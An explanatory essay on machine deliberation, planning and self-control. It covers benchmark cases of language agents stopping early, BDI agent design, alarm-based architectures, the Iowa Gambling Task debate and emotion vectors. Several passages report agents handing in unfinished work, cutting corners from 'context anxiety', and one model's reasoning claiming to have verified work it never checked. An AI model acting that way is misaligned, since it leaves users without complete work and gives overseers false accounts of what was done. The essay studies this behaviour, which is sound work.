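# Testing whether machines deliberate, plan and control themselves, and what that implies for moral agency

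## What does it mean for a machine to deliberate, plan and control itself?

Computer scientists use the word "agent" for any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. This includes robot vacuum cleaners, chess programs and, more recently, software that uses a language model to write code or process invoices for hours without supervision. Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly, for a being that acts for reasons, and moral philosophers more narrowly still, for a being that can answer for what it does. Whether a machine could be an agent in these narrower senses depends largely on whether it can deliberate, plan and control its own behaviour. People readily attribute these capacities to machines, but it is much harder to establish that a machine has them.

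### An agent that stops at page 11

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on long simulated office jobs. In one run, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had to complete 81 pages of documentation and was allowed 1,715 attempts at using its tools. It submitted a final answer after 172 attempts, with only 11 pages complete. The test software sent a neutral request for confirmation, and the model submitted again without doing any more work. The run was still too short for the software to have started condensing the record of earlier steps.

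Agents often stop before they have finished a task. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated patient-advocacy cases, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent called "finish" with required work still to do. Only 219 reached the limit on actions.

Stopping at page 11 could have been a decision, a habit or an error. If it was a decision, the system compared handing in a partial result with carrying on, and chose to hand it in. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents write whole software projects, the older model GPT-5 tended to halt and ask whether it should proceed, which is sensible if somebody is there to reply. Psychologists call an action habitual when a cue triggers it because it earned a reward before, whatever its outcome is worth now, and goal-directed when it stops once the outcome loses its value. Stopping may have become a habit if training had rewarded wrapping up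 after a certain amount of work. If it was an error, some internal state registered the job as complete. Another model in *NL2Repo-Bench*, Qwen3-Thinking, ended 49% of its tasks early, and the suggested explanation is that its reasoning "verified" work that it had never checked. In all three cases, the log would show the same call to submit with 70 pages missing.

### Four things that can come apart

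Deliberation is comparing actions by their reasons or expected results before choosing one. Planning is working out a sequence of actions expected to achieve a goal. Rational control is the capacity to keep behaviour in line with one's goals and evidence, which includes stopping, resisting a strong impulse and changing course. An affective process marks situations as good, bad or urgent and biases behaviour accordingly, whether or not the system feels anything.

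Suppose the system at page 11 compared submitting now with starting page 12, estimated the result of each, and submitted. It deliberated, though probably badly, and it needed no plan, since comparing two next steps does not require working out how to complete the remaining 70 pages. Now suppose the system had drawn up a complete order of work for all 81 pages and stopped at page 11 anyway. Then it had planned, but its control failed, as happens to people who leave projects half finished. A system can also control itself without deliberating or planning. If it counts the outstanding pages after finishing each one and continues while any remain, it avoids stopping early. Its control is limited, however, because it could not change course if the pages turned out to be the wrong ones.

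An affective process is harder to identify in a machine. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes a case that shows why, from when the company put a new Anthropic model into its coding agent, Devin. When the model estimated that it was near the end of its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The behaviour stopped after its engineers enabled a window of one million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) but capped use at 200,000.

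A signal that marked a dwindling supply of tokens as urgent, and made the model more likely to wrap up, would count as an affective process. But a miscalculation could produce the same stops. Cognition also found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and *Lost in Context*, a study of early stopping across reasoning models, attributes it partly to poor estimates of how many tokens a task will need. A model that correctly compares the tokens it has left with the tokens it needs can still stop early if either number is wrong. Enlarging the window does not distinguish between these explanations, because it changes both the estimate and any urgency that depends on the estimate. It is evidence against a habit triggered by the length of the transcript alone, since the permitted length stayed at 200,000 tokens.

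### Models, agents and written reasoning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first adjust the network's numerical weights until it predicts huge quantities of existing text well, then train it further on worked examples and on rewards for good answers. Nobody writes a rule for when it should stop working. Because the model by itself only produces text, Dung denies in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that a bare model has "efficacy", the ability to affect the world without somebody else's mediation.

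A language agent is a language model run in a loop with memory and tools so that it can act over many steps. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the agent as a "wrapper" that passes the task to the model, gets back text and instructions for tools, runs the tools, collects the results and then continues. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 50 finance tasks in two different wrappers, and it succeeded on 18% in one and 84% in the other. The wrappers differed in their tool interface, their connection to the model and their handling of memory, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference caused the gap. We therefore can't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol can keep itself on task without specifying the software around it.

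A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working out an answer. Because this text goes back into the model as input, it can carry intermediate results from one step to the next. It can also look like a transcript of deliberation. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records a run in which the model Qwen3.7-Max, given a research task with several stages, wrote out a hypothesis, a rejected alternative and a way to disprove the hypothesis. After four turns, and without running any experiments, it wrote that it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction. Experiments are needed to determine whether such text steers a model's actions or only accompanies them.

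### Grades of agency

Minimal agency is acting on an environment in pursuit of a goal, in a sense that includes simple learning programs. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, see little reason to deny that a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef, is an agent, or that a vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room is one. They list seven capacities that agents have to different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning and autonomy. On their view, an agent has a profile across these capacities rather than a rank on one scale. The documentation agent meets the minimal standard, but that settles very little about page 11.

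Intentional agency is acting because of states that work as beliefs, desires and intentions. Dung offers two conditions as jointly sufficient for it. The system has informational states that combine flexibly with different motivations and change with new evidence, and it can reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or revise them. Dung leaves open whether a system could qualify with less. The account does not require phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, though Dung acknowledges that many philosophers would dispute this. For the documentation agent to have stopped intentionally, it would have to have stopped because of a state that worked as a belief, such as the belief that the job was done.

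Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to be responsible for what one does. If a hospital were relying on the 70 missing pages, a moral agent could treat that reliance as a reason to continue, and would deserve blame for ignoring it. A machine could order 81 pages correctly without having this capacity.

Philosophers call a being a moral patient if others owe it moral concern, which is a separate question from whether it is a moral agent. An infant is a moral patient because hurting it wrongs it, even though nobody blames it for what it does. Many philosophers tie this status to the ability to suffer, so evidence that a machine plans well would not settle whether it is owed concern. A machine that could suffer would not be responsible for its actions on that basis alone.

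### Why testing should come before ascription

Wong points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* that the standard textbook on artificial intelligence assumes without argument that artificial systems are agents. Wong distinguishes the question of whether a system can act at all from the question of whether a particular piece of its behaviour was an action. Philosophers have mostly discussed the second question because they usually studied healthy adult humans, and nobody doubted that they were agents. With machines, researchers first have to ask whether the system can act at all. They can investigate this by studying its internal mechanisms or its behaviour.

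Most people judge whether something can plan or control itself by its appearance rather than by careful examination, and psychologists have measured how. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) drew on 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters, including a fetus, an infant, adults, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters on a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or a single personal judgment. The ratings of 18 capacities fell along two dimensions. Experience, which accounted for 88% of the variance, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and six other capacities. Agency, which accounted for 8%, covered self-control, planning, thought, memory, communication, emotion recognition and morality.

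The dimensions correlated with different moral judgments. How much respondents thought a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its perceived agency and only 0.22 with its perceived experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. These correlations are based on just 13 characters, and some correlation between agency and punishment was likely because "morality" was itself one of the agency items. The surveys also measured only how people perceived the characters, and didn't test what Kismet could do.

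Language models make appearance a worse guide than it was in 2007. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. A line or two of description can also change people's judgments considerably. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the AI's blame at 47 out of 100 and the user's at 87. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose the means, the ratings were 74 and 50. They were almost the same (73 and 49) when the AI also chose the goal. Participants could reasonably accept the story's description of the AI's autonomy, but in a real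 incident someone has to find out how much autonomy the system had.

### What mistaken ascription costs

Ascribing agency to machines too early can let their makers and users escape blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as mock jurors, each judging two of four accidents involving generative AI. They divided fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the system and the system itself. Of the 190 participants in the main analysis, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the system. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to an AI that had deleted business data and declined to blame the company separately, since "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot carry fault, and asked for a new division of fault.

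In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, part of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. This is a problem only if the deployer should take on the AI's whole share, and Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to that view. But even by the milder standard of scaling everyone's share up in proportion, blame shifted to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments. When reassigning the AI's 15%, one juror also cut the deployer's share from 40% to 30%, raising the victim's from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%.

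The jurors' blame was barely related to how much planning and self-control they saw in AI (a correlation of 0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero). This is compatible with the findings of Gray and colleagues, who compared characters, whereas this correlation compares jurors, who were rating the AI systems they use every day. But it does suggest that people can blame a machine without a settled view that it controls itself.

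A philosophical argument seems to lead to the same escape even when nobody is confused. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that responsibility requires control, and that an operating manual normally transfers control from maker to operator. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. Learning machines break this arrangement because they change their own rules while in use. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores images of terrain it has crossed, notes how hard each crossing was, and uses these records to steer. The rover falls into a hole, though the operator never commanded it to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the rover decided partly on data it gathered after landing. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control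 to be justly held responsible, and calls this the responsibility gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to language agents, whose actions neither the developer nor the user who wrote the prompt can predict.

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, reply that such a gap need not exist. They distinguish between causing a harm, deserving blame for it, and having duties that come with a role. Developers have duties of this last kind, and those who release a system whose decisions nobody can foresee must think harder than other engineers about what might go wrong. Someone who fails in such a duty may deserve blame. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a maker might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without advertising its dangers, but he calls this a different point.

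The dispute depends on what a developer has to foresee. Anyone who had read the figures from *BABA-Bench* could predict that agents of this kind often stop early, even though no one could have predicted a stop at page 11. A company that sells such an agent for work where missing pages hurt people can fairly be held responsible when it stops early. That limits the gap to kinds of failure nobody has yet seen. Law can cover even some of those without settling questions about machine agency. Nguyen and colleagues note that the European Union applies strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence, to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

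Ascribing agency too late causes a different problem, because it leads people to misunderstand what the system does. Someone convinced that a language agent merely emits likely text may assume that an unfinished job ran out of steps, and allow more of them. *BABA-Bench* warns that a larger budget is unlikely to help models that stop early. The fix that Cognition found by accident is hard to explain without supposing that the model tracked how much room it had left, got it wrong and acted on the result, which is close to saying that it had a false belief. Freire and colleagues worry about pareidolia, but they grant that not every psychological description of a machine is mistaken. Misunderstanding a system can also hide risks more serious than an unfinished job. Chai and Railton trace the distinctive risks of AI agents to their freedom to find their own means and intermediate goals, which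 is also what makes them useful. An engineer whose description of a system leaves out such goals will not think to look for them.

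## What kinds of architecture can deliberate?

A system's architecture is what it stores, which processes work on the stored material, and the order in which they run. The best-known architecture for a deliberating machine grew out of the question of why people decide what to do in advance when they can usually decide at the time.

### Intentions as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman answered this question at length in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) and summarised his answer in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). Deliberation takes time, which we often lack when we have to act, so deciding early lets careful thought shape what we do later. We also have to coordinate our own activities and coordinate with other people, which is hard if nothing is settled.

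On this account an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who would like to play basketball this afternoon still has to weigh that against other things, and stops weighing once they intend to play. Bratman's main example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention gives him a problem to solve, which is how to get to the airport, and his other intentions rule out some of the solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting a friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only when choosing between those two.

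For this to work, intentions have to resist reconsideration. Donald Davidson had likened an intention to an interim report, a judgment of what is best given present information, which we have no special reason to keep once the information changes. Bratman replies that rethinking takes time and effort. By the time we act, we have usually fitted other plans around the intention, and dropping it means checking every alternative against them. Suppose you are on your way to the theatre and learn of a concert. If you stopped to think, you would slightly prefer the concert and change your mind. But if thinking it over would take more effort than the better evening is worth, it is reasonable to go to the theatre. Bratman adds that people rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider, but rely on habits, which are reasonable if they serve the person well over the long run.

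### A design for agents with little time

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this account into a specification for a machine. Decision theorists had described an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility (the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability), but they took the list of actions as given and ignored the time the calculation takes. Planning programs did produce their own sequences of actions, but most were designed as if the world would not change while they computed.

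In the 1988 design, the agent's plans are deliberately incomplete. One component proposes ways of filling the gaps, and another proposes new options when the surroundings change. A compatibility filter checks each proposal against what the agent already intends. The agent weighs the compatible options against each other and ignores the incompatible ones unless they trigger the "filter override", a set of conditions important enough to reopen an existing intention. The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation, so it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Bratman and his co-authors accept that a filter this crude may sometimes block a good option or let a bad one through.

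Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a dead display, carrying a new picture tube. On arrival it finds that somebody has turned the contrast down. Turning it up is so much easier than replacing the tube that reconsidering the plan is worthwhile. In another version, Rosie finds that the old tube can be repaired. Comparing repair with replacement is complicated, and repair turns out to be only slightly better, so Rosie would have done better to install the new tube and go on to the next job. They call an agent "cautious" when it reconsiders its plan in light of an incompatible option, and "bold" when it does not.

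No designer can build an override that reopens a plan only when rethinking it will prove worthwhile. Such an override would have to determine in advance whether the new option was better, and the agent might as well adopt that option whenever the override fired. An agent with a feasible override will therefore sometimes reconsider a plan needlessly and sometimes miss a better option, even when it is working properly. One missed opportunity is thus poor evidence that a machine cannot deliberate.

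### The loop, and a blocked corridor

Programmers developed these ideas into belief-desire-intention agents, usually shortened to BDI. They use the three words modestly. As Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, explain, a belief can be the value of a variable or an entry in a database, and an intention can be a running process that the system is able to interrupt. The loop comes in several versions, among them those of Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, and of the textbook slides *Practical Reasoning Agents*. With the compatibility filter from 1988 included, it has six steps:

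1. Update beliefs: the agent takes in an observation and revises its stored picture of the world.
2. Generate options: it lists what it could now try to do.
3. Filter: it discards options that conflict with its existing intentions.
4. Commit: it chooses among the remaining options, stores the choice as an intention, and finds a plan for achieving it.
5. Act: it carries out the next action in the plan.
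6. Reconsider: it checks whether the intention is fulfilled, impossible or in need of rethinking, and then returns to step 1.

Suppose a hospital robot has to take blood samples to the laboratory by 2:30 and plans to use the east corridor. At 2:05 a ward asks it to fetch linen, which would take half an hour. This conflicts with the delivery, so the filter removes it. At 2:08 the robot's camera shows a row of beds blocking the corridor. The robot records the corridor as closed and can no longer use its planned route, but it keeps its intention to deliver the samples because the laboratory is still reachable. Waiting for someone to move the beds could take any amount of time, so the filter removes that option too. The west corridor takes 15 minutes. The basement takes 10, plus a wait of up to 15 minutes for the lift. The robot compares a certain arrival at 2:23 with an arrival somewhere between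 2:18 and 2:33, chooses the west corridor, works out the turns and sets off.

The robot shows all three capacities from the previous section. It deliberates when it compares the two routes, plans when it works out the turns, and controls itself when it gives up the route but still tries to make the delivery.

The designer must also choose how long the robot keeps its intention to make the delivery. *Practical Reasoning Agents* calls an agent "blindly committed" if it keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, and "single-minded" if it also gives up when success looks impossible. Rao and Georgeff add an "open-minded" agent, which also gives up when its desires change. If the laboratory shuts for the day, the blindly committed robot keeps trying to get in, while the single-minded one stops. If a doctor cancels the test while the robot is on its way, only the open-minded robot turns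 back.

Rao and Georgeff had a working example in OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, which ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once. The agent that ordered the landings was single-minded, meaning that it kept to its sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still meet its slot, the agent did not recalculate the sequence, although classical decision theory would have required it to.

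These systems are weakest at step 2. In the Procedural Reasoning System, an early BDI platform, the options come from a library of plans that programmers write in advance. According to the slides, an agent with no plans has no options. A hospital robot built this way could consider the basement only if someone had written a plan that included it. Step 3 may also be missing. In her contribution to *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, Pollack points out that a programmer can use this platform to build an application in which intentions do not narrow the agent's reasoning. A data structure called "intention" may therefore not play the role that Bratman described.

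### How often to think again

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) tested policies for when a robot should reconsider its plans. The robot collects points on a simulated grid called Tileworld. Points appear, vanish and change in value while the robot plans and moves, so no plan stays good for long. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the grid changed and how readily the robot reconsidered.

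*Practical Reasoning Agents* summarizes how cautious robots, which reconsidered after every action, compared with bold robots, which never paused to reconsider. The bold robots did better in a slowly changing world because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering without changing anything. In a fast-changing world, the cautious robots tended to do better because they noticed when a plan was going to fail and could take advantage of unexpected opportunities.

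Georgeff's retelling uses "bold" differently, for a robot that commits to its plan but replans at "crucial" times. He contrasts it with a robot that replans at every change and with ordinary software that never replans. Never replanning beats constant replanning when the world changes slowly, but quickly becomes worse as the world speeds up. In both accounts, which extreme does better depends on how fast the world changes. But the bold robots that did poorly in fast worlds ignored events altogether, so their results don't count against the design Georgeff recommends, which combines commitment with a good override.

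A designer who fixes the policy in advance has to guess how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), let the agent decide for itself by treating deliberation as one more action with a value of its own:

$$V(d) = [U(a_d) - U(a_0)] - C(d)$$

Here *U(a₀)* is the expected utility of the next action in the current plan, *U(a_d)* is the expected utility of the action the agent expects to choose if it deliberates, and *C(d)* is the utility lost to the time spent deliberating. The agent deliberates when *V(d)* is positive and otherwise carries on with its plan. In Tileworld this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies. However, Schut and Wooldridge assumed that it knew the statistics of how its world changed and that these statistics stayed the same, which helped it considerably. An agent doing office work has no such statistics.

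### Layers and alarms

The BDI loop puts everything into one cycle. *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (Sloman, 1998) instead proposes an architecture that combines reactive, deliberative and "meta-management" mechanisms with one or more global alarm systems. A reactive mechanism responds to a condition directly, without comparing alternatives, as when the hospital robot brakes because someone steps in front of it. A deliberative mechanism represents possible actions and compares them before the agent acts. Meta-management monitors and redirects the other processes. For instance, if the robot had recalculated its route nine times in a minute, meta-management could detect the pattern and make it settle on one route. The engineering argument for this extra layer is that a controller that copes with every circumstance is very hard to build, and it is often easier to add a second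 mechanism that monitors and corrects the first.

Schut and Wooldridge's calculation is a narrow kind of meta-management because it controls only whether to deliberate. The broader kind would cover much of what we mean by rational control, including noticing that one's reasoning is repeating itself or that one is about to stop too early.

Affective processes enter the design through alarms. An alarm detects that something needs to change urgently and interrupts or redirects whatever else is going on. It has to be fast, so it relies on crude rules and will sometimes fire for no good reason. Suppose the robot's battery begins to overheat while it is comparing routes. An alarm could immediately stop the comparison and send the robot to a safe place, whereas a filter override would only make the robot consider whether to stop. The "context anxiety" of Cognition's coding agent may have been a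 badly calibrated alarm.

On this theory, many of the states we call emotional are interruptions of this kind. Any agent with limited resources in a fast-changing world would be prone to them, but they would be side effects of useful mechanisms rather than something intelligence requires. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks emotion is much more central to good decision-making.

### What language agents keep and what they drop

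In all these designs, programmers decide what counts as an option and when the agent reconsiders. Language agents hand much of this over to a trained model. An influential early example is the set of characters that Park and colleagues built for *Generative Agents* (2023), who live in a simulated town called Smallville. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe how they work. Each character starts with a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. It then goes through a cycle of observing, reflecting and planning:

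- The program records what the character observes, as sentences in a long file called the memory stream. The language model, a version of GPT-3.5, scores the memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones.
- The program asks the model for broader conclusions from these memories, for example about what the character values or how it gets on with a neighbour.
- The model writes a detailed plan for the day. The program adds the plan to the memory stream, and the model can revise it if something unexpected happens.

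One character's backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. Although nobody had written a party-planning routine, the character invited other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their suggestions into its plans.

Current designs are more general. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", their term for the wrapper described in the previous section. Besides passing text and results between the model and its tools, the harness constructs the prompt, keeps track of the state of the task, and manages the standing instructions and any packaged skills. Set against the BDI loop, the division of labour looks like this:

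| Step | BDI agent | Generative agents | Model plus harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update beliefs | Code revises a stored description of the world | Code records observations; the model rates them and generalises | Code returns the results of actions; the model interprets them |
| Generate options | Code, often from a library of plans | The model | The model |
| Filter against intentions | Code, if the designer includes a filter | No separate step | No separate step |
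| Commit | Code stores an intention | Code stores the model's plan as text | Code may store a plan if the model writes one |
| Act | Code | The model chooses; code carries it out | The model chooses; code carries it out |
| Reconsider | Code, by a rule or a calculation | The model, when events suggest it | The model, potentially at every turn |

A language model's great advantage is that it can generate options nobody put in a library, such as asking the guests what they would enjoy or taking the basement route. But it lacks the machinery that protects a commitment. A plan in the prompt is text that influences the model to some unknown degree, and no separate component checks the next action against it. Van Duijn and colleagues call language models "memory-less functions"; at each call, the harness has to supply again whatever the model needs to remember. In principle, then, the model could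 reopen every question at every turn, like the most cautious robot in Tileworld, or follow an old plan long after events had made it obsolete. Training determines how strongly the model commits to a plan, and usually nobody has chosen that level.

The agent that stopped at page 11 still submitted before finishing, even though the test software's request for confirmation was in effect a reconsideration step supplied from outside. A BDI programmer would have blocked the submission with a simple rule against submitting while pages remain. A harness designer can add the same rule, which would give the agent as a whole better control than the model inside it, at least against this failure.

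### Do such agents have beliefs, desires and plans?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents like those in Smallville have beliefs and desires and form plans based on them. They consider what each of the leading theories of belief and desire implies. According to Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The party planner seems to fit this account, since a sentence in its memory stream about where a neighbour is can serve as a belief, a sentence about wanting to hold a party can serve as a desire, and together they lead to an invitation. Daniel Dennett's theory gives the same result. It says that a system has beliefs if we predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent, and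 explain it better that way than by treating it as a mere artefact. The second condition excludes thermometers, but the party planner seems to meet it, because it is hard to explain what connects the character's many conversations without the goal of a party.

The theories that support the opposite conclusion tie belief or desire to feeling. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief consists partly of dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system that feels nothing would be at most a borderline believer. If a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure at the thought that something is so, an unfeeling system has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that we can conceive of someone who acts purely from duty and takes no pleasure in it. They add that we could learn what visiting aliens believed and wanted while still unsure whether they were conscious.

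The argument succeeds partly because some of these theories require so little. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on Stalnaker's view, even a simple reinforcement learning program could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. We cannot use a theory with that consequence to determine whether the party planner has anything that such a program lacks.

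A more serious objection is that the stored sentences may have little influence on the behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that the program gives the sentences their roles by specifying how the model processes them. But the program determines only which sentences and instructions go into the prompt. The model's response depends on weights learned in training, which included many stories about people who give parties, and it may be able to continue such a story convincingly without using much of the memory stream. The file would then hold the character's "beliefs" only in the way that a novelist's notebook does. Pollack's warning about data structures named "intention" applies with more force here, because in a BDI program we can at least read the code that uses them.

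A follower of Stalnaker or Dennett can reply that the mechanism doesn't matter so long as the agent would behave appropriately across a wide enough range of circumstances. That is a fair reply, but one successful party covers very little of that range. An experimenter could delete the sentence about the party and see whether the invitations stop, or add a sentence saying the venue has closed and see whether the character looks for another. If the behaviour reliably followed such edits, the objection would be much weaker as it applies to beliefs and desires.

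Detecting intentions in Bratman's sense would require a harder test. The experimenter could offer the character planning the party something tempting to do at the same time. An agent that intended to hold the party would normally decline without reconsidering the plan, but would reconsider if the venue burned down. Smallville's code guarantees neither response, so whether its characters have intentions depends on how the model has learned to treat a plan it has already written.

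## Can deliberation be separated from emotion?

Many philosophers have thought that good deliberation leaves emotion out. The Stoics treated fear and anger as mistaken judgments that a wise person would not make, and modern decision theory describes rational choice without mentioning emotion. Sloman's alarms partly fit this view, since they can interrupt thought needlessly. If emotion mainly disturbs reasoning, a machine without emotions has an advantage in deliberating.

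Others think that an agent with limited time cannot deliberate well without something like emotion. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) that a mind with many needs that handles one problem at a time must be able to interrupt itself when something more pressing comes up. He connected emotion with that interruption. Such a mind also has to stop searching at some point. Simon's stopping rules included impatience, which ends a search after a certain time and takes the best option found so far, and discouragement, which ends it once the available methods have failed. The agent that submitted 11 pages out of 81 evidently had a bad stopping rule.

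Simon's argument shows that an agent needs some mechanism to set priorities and end deliberation, but the mechanism could be quite unemotional. Schut and Wooldridge's agent, for example, decided whether to keep thinking by subtracting one number from another. Whether people or language models rely on anything closer to emotion is an empirical question, and the best-known evidence about people comes from patients with brain damage.

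### Somatic markers

Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is roughly a theory of gut feeling. *Unconscious knowledge* explains that the brain stores an association between the facts of a situation and the body's reaction to it. When a similar situation comes up, the association revives the same type of emotion, which draws the person towards an option or away from it. The body may react again, but more often the brain bypasses the body through what Damasio calls the "as-if body loop". The hypothesis therefore doesn't require a new bodily reaction for every good decision, which leaves some room for markers in a system that has no body.

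Damasio locates these associations in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. People with damage there keep average intelligence and memory but decide badly in daily life, according to the review *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes one such patient who could compare two possible dates for an appointment but could not bring the comparison to an end. He spent most of half an hour weighing them, and when Damasio picked one, he agreed at once.

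Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task, to measure the problem. The player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Each card from decks A and B pays $100, and each card from C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a fine. Ten cards from deck B pay $1,000 but include a single fine of $1,250, for a net loss of $250. Ten cards from deck C pay $500 but include small fines totaling $250, for a net gain of $250. Over ten cards, A loses as much as B and D gains as much as C, so a player must give up the larger payments to finish ahead.

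*Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* recounts that healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, while patients with ventromedial damage preferred the bad ones throughout. The Iowa group also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Healthy players began to show a response before they drew from a bad deck, but the patients did not. In 1997 the group also claimed that healthy players start making good choices before they know which strategy is better.

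### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, challenged the 1997 claim by repeating the experiment with a structured questionnaire instead of the Iowa group's open questions about what players thought was going on. According to Stocco and Fum (2007), the questionnaire detected relevant knowledge earlier than the Iowa group had, and this knowledge correlated with how well people played. Players who already know which decks are good don't need an unconscious signal to find them.

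Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not recorded skin conductance. Both points are true, but later experiments that measured skin conductance have given the hypothesis little support. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* describes an experiment by Fernie and Tunney in which people played well although their anticipatory skin responses did not distinguish good decks from bad ones at any stage. Most had partial knowledge of the game, typically from around the twentieth card. The paper's own tests, in a game whose odds changed as people played, did not support the hypothesis either.

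Patients with ventromedial damage may choose badly because they are slow to give up a first impression, not necessarily because they lack emotional signals. The bad decks look best at first, since deck B carries no fine until the ninth card. When Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, these patients played normally.

The dispute gives more support to one part of Damasio's idea, that knowing the better option does not guarantee choosing it. Maia and McClelland found that their players reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found in the same data that players were prone to shortsighted choices. Bechara and colleagues attributed this gap between knowing and doing to emotion. The gap is real, but the game does not show that emotion causes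 it. Anyone testing a machine should therefore measure what the system knows about its options separately from what it chooses.

### Language models at the card table

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to four small open language models. With no emotional material in the prompt, the agents chose the good decks more often as they played. An agent that wrote itself short notes on strategy learned at close to the human pace.

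The researchers then had each model write a scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion, and left the scene in the conversation during the game. On average, the scenes didn't reliably change how the models played, but angry scenes had an effect in some combinations of model and agent design. With one simple design, an angry scene made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier, but it made GPT-oss-20b settle later. Neither change led to reliably better or worse choices afterwards.

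So a language model can learn from losses in this game without anyone first putting it in a mood. An affective process might still be involved, because the model might internally mark a $1,250 fine as bad, much as Damasio describes. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

### Finding 171 emotion vectors

The most detailed attempt so far is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in April. It studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model whose "context anxiety" had troubled Cognition's engineers. The study began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers told it not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour,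 dialogue and circumstances.

The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which at each layer of the network is a long list of numbers. They averaged the activity over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity, which they call an emotion vector. Researchers can use it as a probe to measure how strongly the emotion concept is active at a given word. They can also add it to the activity while the model is running, which is called steering.

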